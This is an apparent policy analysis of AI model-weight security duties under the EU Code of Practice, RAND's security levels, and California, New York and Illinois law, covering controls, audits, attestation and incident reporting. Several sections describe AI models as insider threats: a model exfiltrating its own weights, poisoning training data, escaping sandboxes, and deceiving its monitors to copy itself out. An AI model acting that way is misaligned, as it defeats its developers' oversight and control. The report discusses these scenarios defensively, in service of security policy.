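| | RAND's OC3 | "Non-state external threats" in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| People | Ten experienced professionals | "Roughly comparable to" ten experienced cybersecurity professionals |
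| Time | Several months | Several months |
| Budget for the operation | Up to $1 million | Up to EUR 1 million |
| Existing resources | Major attack infrastructure | Major cyberattack infrastructure |
| Access at the start | None for outsiders; insiders with far fewer resources also belong to the class | None; insiders have their own definition |
| Link to a state | Irrelevant, because resources define the class | Non-state actors only |

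The change of currency makes little difference. Neither does defining insiders and outsiders separately, because the Security Goal has to cover both. Together the two definitions describe roughly the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop.

The difference in the last row is substantive. RAND's scheme classes a ten-person intelligence agency operation lasting a few months as OC3, but the EU Code's definition excludes it because the team works for a state. The difference is smaller in practice, because a defence that stops a criminal gang will often stop an equally small team of spies.

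RAND also defines SL3 by how often the defenses succeed, as a system that can probably stop most OC3 operations. The EU Code requires security measures that meet a goal but doesn't specify how often they must succeed. Two developers could therefore name the same attackers, while one aims to stop half of their attempts and the other nearly all.

The Code names RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* only in Measure 7.3, as an example of relevant guidance. Under that measure, a developer has to describe how far its security measures align with international standards or other relevant guidance. It doesn't have to follow RAND's recommendations.

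Even without a number, the definitions make some companies' earlier promises more exact. xAI left its "motivated non-state actor" undefined, but having signed this chapter, it must now plan for ten professionals with several months and EUR 1 million. OpenAI, whose framework named no particular attackers, must name them in its Security Goal. The glossary's examples of insiders include senior management and a senior member of the research team, so the insiders Anthropic left out of ASL-3 would be hard to exclude from its Security Goal.

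### How SL3 entered the drafts and left them

An earlier draft of the code named SL3 explicitly. Commenters on the first draft had wanted more concrete requirements, so the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) committed developers to security "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark" and encouraged them to work towards SL4 if they expected states to attack. It also contained long lists of controls and a target of applying them to 100% of the copies of unreleased weights. The drafters said they expected feedback on the level they had chosen.

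After feedback that the security measures were too prescriptive, Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, turned the controls into "illustrative examples". It required developers to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" but let them choose how. It also replaced the word "benchmark" with "goal", which was a substantive change because RAND's benchmark is a list of measures, whereas the level itself is defined by the kind of attacker a developer must be able to withstand.

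The third draft was stricter about state attackers. It required a developer that reasonably foresaw OC4 attackers to implement security in line with at least SL4, which the second draft had only encouraged. In one worked example, the drafters required SL4 before a model could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, and noted that the necessary measures did not yet exist. A developer that adopted this example as its own rule would have had to stop short of building such a model.

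The final text of July 2025 dropped both SL3 and SL4. The drafts had come with notes explaining each round of changes, but the final chapter has none, so the reason is a matter of inference. In an accompanying statement, the chairs mention only difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints". There are several plausible explanations:

- RAND had said that its benchmarks were not a compliance regime.
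- A European legal duty would have depended on a document that a private American institute controls.
- If, as one estimate from that month had it, no company met SL3, every signatory would have started out in breach.

Industry pressure may also have contributed, but there is little public evidence for this. According to IAPP, a group of European lawmakers complained that Parliament had not been consulted on significant late changes, although most providers had reportedly received the full draft. A technology trade association told IAPP that the final code had streamlined the safety and security measures but was still too prescriptive. Both statements are about the code in general.

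The third draft named a security level but left the controls open. The final text names no level, but it requires a developer to implement each listed control or provide a substitute and justify it. An inspector can check this version more easily, because it is clearer whether a developer has a registry than whether it meets SL3. The final text is therefore not simply weaker, although outsiders lost a convenient way to compare companies.

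The final text clearly covers fewer assets than the drafts did. Both drafts covered "associated assets", which the third draft defined as any information critical to training, such as algorithmic insights, training data and code, but the specific controls in the final version protect only the weights. Associated assets still appear in the glossary's definition of exfiltration, apparently as a leftover from an earlier version. Article 55 may still require developers to protect their algorithms, since Recital 115 mentions them, but the EU Code contains no controls designed for that.

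### The listed controls

Appendix 4.1 covers ordinary company security, such as multi-factor authentication, strong passwords, filtering of suspicious emails, rules for portable drives and prompt software updates. It also includes "zero trust architecture", a design in which no device gets access merely because it is on the company's network. Most of these measures correspond to RAND's two lowest security levels. The next three appendices deal with weights and with the people, software and models that might take them.

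| Appendix | Objective | Listed control |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | Account for every stored copy | Secure registry of all devices and locations that hold weights |
| 4.2 | Prevent copying to unmanaged devices | Access management, with alerts when someone copies weights to such a device |
| 4.2 | Protect weights in storage and transit | At least 256-bit encryption, with the keys on a dedicated security chip |
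| 4.2 | Protect weights in temporary storage | Decryption only for legitimate use, into memory that doesn't keep data |
| 4.2 | Protect weights in use | Confidential computing "as appropriate" |
| 4.2 | Prevent physical access | Data centres open only to necessary staff, with regular inspections |
| 4.3 | Prevent unnecessary access | Explicit permission for each person and program, checked at least every six months |
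| 4.3 | Reduce software flaws and data leaks | Security review of every program that can reach the weights |
| 4.3 | Reduce the risk of exfiltration | Hardened interfaces, for example with limits on output |
| 4.3 | Reduce the risk from insiders and hijacked accounts | Few people with access through unhardened interfaces |
| 4.4 | Keep hostile applicants away from the weights | Background checks |
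| 4.4 | Make staff aware of insider threats | Training in recognising and reporting them |
| 4.4 | Reduce the risk that a model copies itself out | Sandboxes, which confine a model to an isolated environment |
| 4.4 | Reduce the risk of sabotage | Checking training data for tampering |

The registry comes first because a company can't encrypt or monitor a copy it has forgotten. An alert can help prevent a theft only if someone responds before the copying finishes; otherwise, the company just has a record of it. An engineer could copy a one-terabyte model to a fast portable drive in about 17 minutes at 1 gigabyte per second.

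A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, too many to try, so an attacker will try to steal the key instead. The developer therefore has to keep keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to hold them securely. Encryption makes a stolen drive useless but doesn't by itself protect a running model, because the processor needs the unencrypted weights. Confidential computing, which RAND placed at SL4, would protect the weights while the model runs.

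The effectiveness of some controls depends heavily on how the developer sets them. If a developer relied only on six-monthly access checks, an engineer who changed teams the day after a check could keep access to the weights for almost half a year. The EU Code gives no figure for output limits, so a developer could set a limit of 10 gigabits per second, which would let a terabyte leave in about 13 minutes, or 1 megabit per second, which would take 93 days. Even the slower limit might not stop the attacker described in the glossary, who has several months, unless someone is also watching the traffic.

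The list is weakest on employees who turn disloyal. A background check may catch someone who applies for a job in order to steal, but it does little about an engineer who passed the check years ago and has now been offered a $500,000 bribe. RAND's SL3 would require a second person to approve particularly sensitive actions, but Appendix 4 has no such rule. The Security Goal still has to cover bribed engineers, so a developer would need to add a similar safeguard.

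Another part of the same chapter requires developers to let independent evaluators test a model, which creates new ways to gain access to it. Evaluators must also be able to test the version with the fewest safeguards, because testing a model that refuses to answer reveals little about what it can do. They may work through an API, at the developer's offices or on hardware the developer supplies, and sometimes they need to see the model's internal values. Both known leaks of weights came through trusted outsiders. To address this risk, the EU Code requires evaluators to have suitable security of their own, but each developer has to decide how much access it can safely give.

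### The model as an insider

The glossary's definition of "insider threats" includes disgruntled employees, industrial spies, accidental leaks, and AI models that exfiltrate their own weights.

The idea first appeared in the third draft, to account for "rogue internal deployment". Developers increasingly use their own models to write code and run experiments, and a model doing this work needs accounts, passwords and permission to use the company's computers. Like an employee, it already has access to the network, so defences that keep outsiders out do not stop it. The model may also help train its successor, and the draft also gives the example of a model that poisons training data and plants hidden weaknesses in the software that runs later models.

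The American state laws leave unclear whether a model counts as a "party" that developers must guard against. The EU Code resolves this by requiring every signatory of the EU chapter to include its own models among the attackers in its Security Goal.

Only some of the controls for human insiders work on a model. Developers cannot run a background check on a model, and awareness training helps only the people around it. The registry, the copying alerts and the limits on output work equally well against human insiders and models. So does the access list, because it applies to software as well as to people. The sandbox is the main control aimed specifically at models.

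Sandboxes failed at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, when models undergoing security tests attacked real organisations. The attacks show that a developer can wrongly believe it has isolated a model, although they were not thefts of weights. A sandbox with a badly configured connection won't contain a model skilled at finding such mistakes, and each new model is likely to be better at finding them.

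The EU Code lists sandboxes under an objective of reducing risk, whereas its objective for copying to unmanaged devices is prevention. The more limited objective for sandboxes is realistic, and it means that a developer shouldn't rely on the sandbox alone. If the servers that hold the weights are on a separate network with a slow outgoing connection, a model that escapes from its test environment still has to get terabytes of data past a second barrier that it doesn't control.

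### State attackers and the costliest controls

The stated minimum covers criminal gangs but not foreign intelligence services, the attackers that many people worry about most. A developer has to plan for those services only if they count as "other expected threat actors".

Under the glossary's definition of "including", that phrase makes expected attackers of any kind part of the minimum, so a developer may not list a state as expected and then exclude it. The phrase should also cover a gang whose AI tools let it do the work of 100 people, because a developer can expect such a gang even though it no longer fits the definition of an ordinary outside attacker.

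The EU Code doesn't explain what makes an attacker "expected" or who decides. A developer that expects a top-priority state operation has to include it in the Security Goal and explain how its measures meet the goal. RAND thought in 2024 that no developer could meet such a goal for a model that serves customers over the internet. The developer could hold the model back, or plan for ordinary state operations while admitting that it can't stop the most determined ones, but it would be much easier to conclude that no state attack is likely. The third draft's test of reasonable foreseeability was somewhat firmer, because a threat can be reasonably foreseeable whether or not the developer admits to expecting it. A developer that has publicly warned about foreign spies would struggle to justify ruling out a state attack under either wording.

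The phrase "as appropriate" raises a similar problem. It qualifies confidential computing, one of the most demanding items on the list, and the requirement that weights be "always encrypted". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. This definition doesn't mention cost, whereas the ordinary meaning would let a company skip whatever it found too expensive.

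The drafting history supports the stricter interpretation. The second draft called for confidential computing once it was "available and practical", and the third called for it "if feasible". Both would have excused a company that found the technology too immature. Under the final wording, the requirement depends mainly on whether the model is dangerous enough to need confidential computing. A developer therefore has a weak excuse for leaving the weights readable in memory if its model could help build biological weapons, though the excuse may be good for a less dangerous model. Companies will probably argue that a control can't be "suitable" if it doesn't yet work reliably, which would bring back part of the feasibility test.

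### Who has signed

Signing is voluntary. According to Euronews (2025), about 26 companies were among the first to sign, by 1 August 2025. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. An earlier version of the list had 28 names, but the leading developers on it all remain. Many of the other signatories are small companies, which this chapter does not affect in practice unless they train a model with systemic risk.

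xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of the code, which it said restricted innovation. TechInformed noted in 2025 that no Chinese company had signed, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI were still missing from the list in September 2026.

These companies remain bound by Article 55 if they put a model with systemic risk on the EU market. They lose legal certainty, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). They have to show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means, which the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* says may take more time and effort. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life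 Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

A signatory with a registry, encrypted weights and a thoughtful Security Goal is in a strong position, but the Commission could still find its security inadequate. The preamble to the code's third draft stated that following the code was not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET describes the signatories' advantage as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume they comply, but this slightly overstates it because the AI Act reserves that presumption for harmonised European standards.

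Because the code is voluntary, it is harder to keep up to date. The chairs recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. But the preamble to the third draft implied that an update would bind only the companies that signed that update. A developer that disliked a new control could decline to sign and try to persuade the Commission that the old controls were still adequate.

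Still, the EU Code probably affects companies that reject it. CSET expects it to indicate how much rigour the Commission will look for in any alternative. Meta's 2025 framework named no attackers, so to show that its protection is adequate, Meta would have to say which attackers it protects against. The Commission could then compare them with the attackers that Meta's competitors have to plan for, a team of ten professionals with EUR 1 million.

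## How compliance with a security duty can be checked

The Commission can compare developers' written Security Goals, but finding out whether a developer meets its goal is much harder. A theft would be the clearest evidence that it doesn't. But a theft may go undetected, so a long period without a known theft is weaker evidence of good security than it seems.

Suppose a well-protected developer has a 2% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, a badly protected one has a 20% chance, and victims notice half of all thefts. The well-protected developer then has a 99% chance of a year without a known theft, and the badly protected one has a 90% chance. If an observer initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be either kind, one year without a known theft should raise their estimate of the chance that it is well protected from 50% to only 52%. Five such years should raise it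 to only 62%.

Publishing the details of a defence would help outsiders judge it, but would also help thieves. A thief who knows that a company reviews its access logs every Monday can copy the weights on Monday night and have almost a week before anyone looks. A developer therefore usually has to trust assessors with confidential details before they can judge its security properly.

### Whether a control exists, works and is enough

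An inspector can check whether a control exists, whether it works in practice, and whether all the controls together would stop the attacker the developer has named. A company can do well on one of these and badly on the others. In September 2013 assessors certified that the US retailer Target met the payment card industry's security standard. By mid-December hackers had used a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor to get in and take the details of about 40 million cards. Target had installed software that detected the hackers' malicious code and raised alerts, but its staff did not act on them in time.

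No single method answers all three questions.

| Method | Do the controls exist? | Do they work? | Would they stop the named attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published self-description | Yes, if the developer is honest | No | No |
| Confidential report to a regulator | Yes, in more detail | Partly, if it includes test results | The developer's argument only |
| Outside security review | Yes | For the systems and period examined | An expert opinion |
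| Simulated attack | Only those the testers run into | Yes, on the routes they try | Up to the testers' own ability |
| Bug bounty | No | For public-facing software | No |
| Staff integrity test | No | For the staff tested | Only for small temptations |
| Hardware attestation | Yes, on the machines that respond | Partly: the expected software is running | No |
| Whistleblower | Yes | Often | Rarely |
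| Incident report | Sometimes | Reveals what failed | Only after an attack |

Developers' published descriptions of their own security cost little to produce and let outsiders compare companies, but they depend on the developer's honesty. A confidential report can be much more detailed, because the developer doesn't have to worry about thieves reading it. The regulator still relies on the developer's own account, unless it can demand the underlying records.

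Outside reviewers can check compliance by examining a developer's security records. The SOC 2 report, a common kind of review in the United States, comes in two types. A Type 1 report covers whether a company's controls were suitably designed on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period, usually several months. Reviewers normally check samples, which are better for finding widespread carelessness than for finding a single gap that a thief could use. For example, if 5 of the 200 people who can reach the weights should have lost their access, a reviewer who checks 25 names at random will miss all 5 about half the time.

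In a simulated attack, often called red-teaming, testers try to break in as a real attacker would. A success proves that there is a hole, but a failure proves much less. If ten independent attempts all fail, the true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 failed attempts. The calculation also assumes that the testers are as good as the attacker, but they can't blackmail an engineer and may put in much less work. Five testers working for three months put in 15 person-months, less than half of what a gang of ten puts in over four months and about 1% of RAND's OC4 operation.

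A bug bounty pays members of the public for flaws they report. Far more people can take part than a company could hire, but they can test only the systems they can reach, usually the website and the API rather than the servers that hold the weights. Companies offering bounties also compete with other buyers. A researcher who could sell a browser flaw to a government for $500,000 has a strong financial reason not to report it for a tenth of that.

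Staff integrity tests check whether employees follow security rules and report attempts to make them break those rules, which technical tests miss. A tester might pose as a recruiter who asks for internal documents, or as a manager who wants a colleague to skip an approval. These tests can't show what an engineer would do when offered a real $500,000, and frequent tests may make staff distrust the security team they are supposed to confide in.

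### How a chip can vouch for its software

Hardware attestation lets a verifier check a machine without visiting it. The chip's maker gives each chip a secret signing key. At startup, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software the machine loads, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the code. The verifier sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprint and sends both back.

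The signature confirms that a genuine chip produced the reply, and the random number confirms that the reply is fresh. The verifier then compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. A developer can set its key server to release the weights' decryption key only to machines that pass, so the check also prevents some thefts.

Attestation does not detect flaws in approved software, because the software's fingerprint still matches. It also does not detect a forgotten, unencrypted copy of the weights on another server. Signatures can be forged too. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail. They attached less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory, extracted signing keys from Intel chips, and could then produce convincing replies for unprotected machines. The attack needs physical access to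 a server, so it is a bigger worry when someone other than the developer runs the data centre.

Attestation could let a regulator confirm remotely that a developer's machines are running approved software, without seeing the weights. The EU Code calls for attested hardware "as appropriate", but doesn't require the developer to send the attestation results to anyone.

### Assurance under the EU Code

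Appendix 4.5 of the EU Code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, covers most of these methods. Signatories must test their networks and buildings through frequent red-teaming, run bug bounties for public-facing services, test staff integrity periodically and give outsiders a secure channel for reporting problems. They must also install intrusion detection on all networks and devices, and employ a team that responds to the alerts. Target had intrusion detection but not enough staff responding to its alerts.

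Outside review is the weak point, because a signatory needs regular independent security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and it judges this itself. A security team that lacks expertise may not recognise the gap. The largest developers, whose weights are worth the most, will also find it easiest to claim they need no outside help.

The EU Code is stricter about tests of what a model can do than about security reviews. Those tests generally need independent outside evaluators, however expert the developer's own staff are, and a developer that used none must explain why in its Model Report. The Code requires no similar explanation from a developer that has had no outside security review. Each outside reviewer is one more person who learns where the weights are and how the company guards them, which justifies choosing reviewers carefully and having them work on site, but not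 doing without them.

If a developer commissions a security review, it must include any available report in the Model Report, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. The AI Office therefore sees reviews that are not public, but a developer could limit this by agreeing strict confidentiality terms with the reviewer. For its most capable models, the developer must normally update the Model Report at least every six months. One reason to update it sooner is a near miss, meaning a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. A failed attempt to steal the weights might qualify if it undermined the developer's case that the risk was acceptable.

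The Model Report contains the developer's own argument that its controls are enough, but no independent evidence that the argument is right. For that, the Commission has to use its powers under the AI Act, which apply to developers whether or not they signed the code:

- Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or other technical means, including source code.
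- Under Article 93 it can ask a developer to take measures to comply, and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Under Article 101 it can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer for inadequate security and for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. The maximum fine is EUR 15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of EUR 20 billion, that is EUR 600 million, several hundred times the maximum for a single violation of the state laws. A developer therefore has much more reason to be accurate when it tells the AI Office that it encrypts every copy of its weights than when it says so on its website.

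These powers are better suited to checking documents and models than to checking defences. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate "the general-purpose AI model", but the security duty also covers the physical infrastructure. None of the four articles mentions entering a developer's data centre or trying to break into its network. The Commission could probably demand the results of the developer's own red-teaming under Article 91, and a refusal could lead to a fine. It is unclear whether the Commission could insist on a new attack by testers it chooses.

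The AI Office also needs staff who can judge whether a security argument is sound. When the chairs who drafted the chapter presented it in July 2025, they called for the AI Safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. They praised the existing staff but warned that constant deadlines left nobody to follow developments at the frontier. They pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which has recruited experts from leading developers by approaching them directly, paying well above normal government salaries and hiring fast. Security specialists who understand both AI clusters and state attackers are at least as hard to find as those experts.

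### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the main way the state goes beyond California and New York, and says the audit covers compliance with the act's obligations. The Illinois General Assembly's text is narrower. It has the auditor check compliance with "this Section", which covers frameworks and transparency reports. The audit does not cover the separate sections on incident reports and whistleblowers.

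The audit covers weight security. The law requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so if the framework promises monthly reviews of access to the weights, the auditor should check whether they took place. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff real authority to carry out the framework.

The report has to state whether the developer has "substantially complied", a phrase the act doesn't define. A company that held eleven of twelve promised reviews would probably pass, but one that held only two probably wouldn't. The auditor must describe and explain any material deviations and recommend improvements, so a reader may learn about the missed review even if the verdict is favourable. A favourable verdict doesn't protect the company from a penalty, because the penalty provision for failing to comply with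 a framework has no qualifier like "substantially". The attorney general could use the auditor's own description of a deviation as evidence.

The rules on who may audit deal mainly with financial conflicts of interest. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the results. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which may be reluctant to displease a client it wants to keep. Auditors of company accounts have the same problem. The auditor also needs demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in "the safety of frontier models". A firm that specialises in dangerous model behaviour could meet this requirement while knowing very little about how to break into data centres.

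Auditors can see all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted frameworks. The developer may make them read on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. These restrictions sensibly protect documents that describe how to reach the weights, but they slow the audit and make it harder for anyone else to check. The act gives auditors a right to materials but doesn't mention a right to test systems, so an auditor could read the results of a simulated attack without being able to order one.

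Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the act allows redactions there too. The act also exempts any unredacted report "in the possession of" the two bodies from public records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during an investigation. Ordinarily, though, the EU's AI Office will know more about a developer's weight security than the officials who enforce the Illinois act.

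An Illinois audit will be good evidence that the promised controls exist, and some evidence that staff use them. It won't establish that the controls are enough, because the auditor measures the company against the company's own framework.

### California's attorney general and the new auditor laws

California does not require audits, and the attorney general, who enforces SB 53, usually needs a reason to investigate. The subpoena served on OpenAI in October 2026 followed a very public attack. If a developer failed to review access to its weights and no public incident followed, the attorney general would have no such reason unless an employee reported the failure.

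Whistleblowers are especially important for checking compliance with security duties. California and Illinois protect "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who guards weights should normally qualify, since some weight thefts count as such incidents. Illinois protects reports of a substantial danger from catastrophic risk and reports of any violation of its act. An engineer there who knows that the company has skipped a promised security check can therefore report it without proving that anyone was in danger. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. Contractors may not be protected, because the definition mentions only employees. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, so employees there have to rely on the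 state's general employment law.

The EU Code treats whistleblowing more lightly. It gives yearly reminders of the company's whistleblower policy and an absence of retaliation as examples of a healthy risk culture. The Code's chairs thought EU law left gaps and asked the AI Office to open a dedicated whistleblower channel, which it did in November 2025.

In September 2026 California enacted two laws on outside assessment of AI. Governor Newsom approved SB 813, on independent verification organisations, on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records the enactment of a companion law on AI auditors the same day. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The office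 of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, called it a first-in-the-nation framework in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

These laws should make it easier to find a credible auditor, but they don't appear to require a frontier developer to hire one for its weight security. According to a 2025 California State Assembly analysis, AB 1405 as it then stood defined a "covered audit" as one that a state statute requires. If that definition survived, the audit standards would have little to do with SB 53, which requires no audit, though they would matter a great deal if California later copied the Illinois duty. Ziosi argues that the state will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, and a registry of auditors is a plausible first step.

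### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press called it an agreement to "self-police". Trump described it as morally binding, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

An external auditor who reports to a board could still do some good, particularly at companies whose directors know little about security, but the accord doesn't give any official a legal right to see the findings. A developer also couldn't use the accord to avoid the Illinois audit, because the accord is voluntary. The Illinois act allows companies to comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document only if it requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent to or stricter than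 the state's.

### A theft that has injured nobody

As a check on compliance, incident reports come too late to prevent a theft, but they can help officials limit the damage and warn other developers. Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer confirms that an outside group copied the weights of its best model. No one has been hurt and the weights have not appeared online. The developer has signed the EU Code and is large enough that all three state laws apply to it.

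Measure 9.3 of the EU Code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". The initial report must describe what happened, who was harmed and what the developer is doing about it. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days after that.

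A lawyer could make two arguments against this duty. First, the deadline applies when the "involvement of their model" led to the breach, and here the model was only the thing stolen. Second, the AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure, and doesn't list data breaches. Under the EU Code's glossary, the act's definitions prevail.

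Neither argument is very strong. The same glossary defines exfiltration as access or transfer by the model itself "and/or an unauthorised actor", which would be odd if human thieves didn't count. A developer that lost weights worth billions would also struggle to deny that it had suffered serious harm to property. Under the recitals, signatories should read the text in light of its purpose, and reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

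In California, New York and Illinois the developer has no duty to report. All three count unauthorised access to weights, modification or exfiltration as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The other parts of the definition don't help:

- Harm from a catastrophic risk can include more than $1 billion in lost property, and property can be intangible. But the harm must arise from a frontier model doing something, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. In this case people did the stealing.
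- Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception by a model counts even without an injury, but this model deceived nobody.

The duty to warn authorities within 24 hours of an imminent risk of death doesn't apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents. A developer could believe the thieves were about to use the model in an attack and still have no duty under these acts to tell anyone until a person was hurt.

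The result changes if the model copied out its own weights by tricking the company's monitoring. That would probably count as deception that subverts the developer's controls, provided it happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

| Deadline for a theft confirmed on 1 March 2027, with no injury | Outside hackers take the weights | The model deceives its monitors and copies itself out |
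|---|---|---|
| EU Code | 6 March | 6 March |
| California SB 53 | None | 16 March (15 days) |
| New York RAISE Act | None | 4 March (72 hours) |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | 4 March (72 hours) |

If an autonomous AI agent working for the hackers had carried out the theft, the first item on the list might apply after all. The developer would then have to decide whether copying a file amounts to "loss of" property when the owner still has the original, and whether the copy was worth more than $1 billion. A fall in the company's share price would not count, because the New York and Illinois acts exclude losses in the value of equity.

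Earlier bills would have required a report in the original case. SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act treated theft of weights as a safety incident, reportable within 72 hours, if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The present rule's one practical advantage is that injury is easier to establish than increased risk. But it delays the report until after the time when it would have been most useful to officials. The developer may never report the theft at all, since it may never learn that a particular attacker used its stolen model. Ziosi lists getting enough information about serious incidents to the government among California's remaining tasks. Removing the injury requirement for confirmed thefts of weights would be a small change to the text of all three acts.

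### What outside raters have found

Several outside groups grade developers' safety practices. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices in the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%, so much of what the researchers looked for was missing from all of them.

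The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is broader. For the July 2025 edition, independent experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators in six areas, using public documents and answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+. The December edition covered eight companies, and again none scored above a C+. In July, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. This matters because staff may be the only people who know that a company has broken a promise.

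These results measure disclosure more than security. The overall scores also cover many subjects besides weight protection, such as how a company tests for dangerous abilities and who can overrule its chief executive. The raters can't see inside the companies, so they would give a high score for well-described controls that were never installed and a low score for excellent defences that a vague framework didn't describe. Their findings do support the narrower complaint that most frameworks contain too little detail for an auditor to check much against them. The Institute also campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, though it left the grading to outside experts.

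### Whether the government should attack the developers

Auditors can confirm that a developer has a registry of weights, that its access list is current and that two people approved each copy. Some security specialists conclude that this is all an audit can do, and that no auditor can certify that a developer would withstand a foreign intelligence service. They are mostly right, because auditors work with documents, samples and a few months of other people's tests, and state attackers' best methods are secret.

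One way to check compliance is to have people with state-level skills attack the developer's systems. The US cybersecurity agency CISA already does this to other parts of the government. In 2023 its red team broke into a federal agency without warning, partly through a server with a known, unpatched flaw, and went unnoticed for about five months. An auditor might have found the unpatched server, but would have been much less likely to discover how long the agency's defenders would take to notice an intruder.

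Financial regulation offers a way to check security without relying on intelligence agencies. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required selected financial firms to undergo "threat-led penetration testing" at least every three years. Testers study the firm's likely attackers and imitate them against its live systems while a public authority supervises. The authority then confirms that the test met the requirements, but rightly doesn't certify that the firm is secure. A similar rule for model weights could start from the Security Goal that signatories of the EU Code already have to write.

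Letting intelligence agencies do the testing raises serious objections. An agency that breaks into a developer learns how to do it again, and some governments would like the weights for themselves. A company might not welcome a test by a foreign agency, such as the NSA testing a European developer. Agencies also keep some software flaws secret for their own spying and would be reluctant to reveal them in a test. Even a very good test would leave out the threats and large bribes that a hostile state might use on a company's staff, because the law forbids agencies to use them.

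Some of these problems have practical answers. The testers can try to steal a decoy, a file of random numbers as large as the real weights and stored under the same protection, so that a successful theft doesn't leak the real weights. They can start with an ordinary employee's login to imitate a corrupt or hacked insider without bribing anyone. The developer can choose among approved testers from friendly countries. Such a test would still fall far short of an OC5 operation, so passing it would not prove that a developer is at SL5. But a developer that failed would learn of a weakness that its audits had missed before a real attacker found it.

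The voluntary tests under Executive Order 14409 measure what a model can do to other people's computers, and the order has no equivalent test for the developer's own. Regulators could start with the cheapest version, requiring the largest developers to commission a decoy test each year and report the result in confidence. The AI Office might be able to ask for this under the existing Code, which already calls for frequent red-teaming, but the three states would need new legislation or a developer willing to commit to the test in its framework.

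## Which developers the duties bind

The EU decides which developers have security duties by the compute used to train their models, while the three states also consider revenue. A company can therefore have a full security duty in the EU and none in the United States.

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The duties don't depend on revenue, so a start-up with 30 employees that puts such a model on the EU market must provide the same "adequate" cybersecurity as Google. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users.

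California, New York and Illinois set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. A company above that threshold is a frontier developer, but the framework duty, including the clause on weights, applies only if the company is also *large*, meaning that its gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A developer whose revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2027 therefore becomes large in January 2028.

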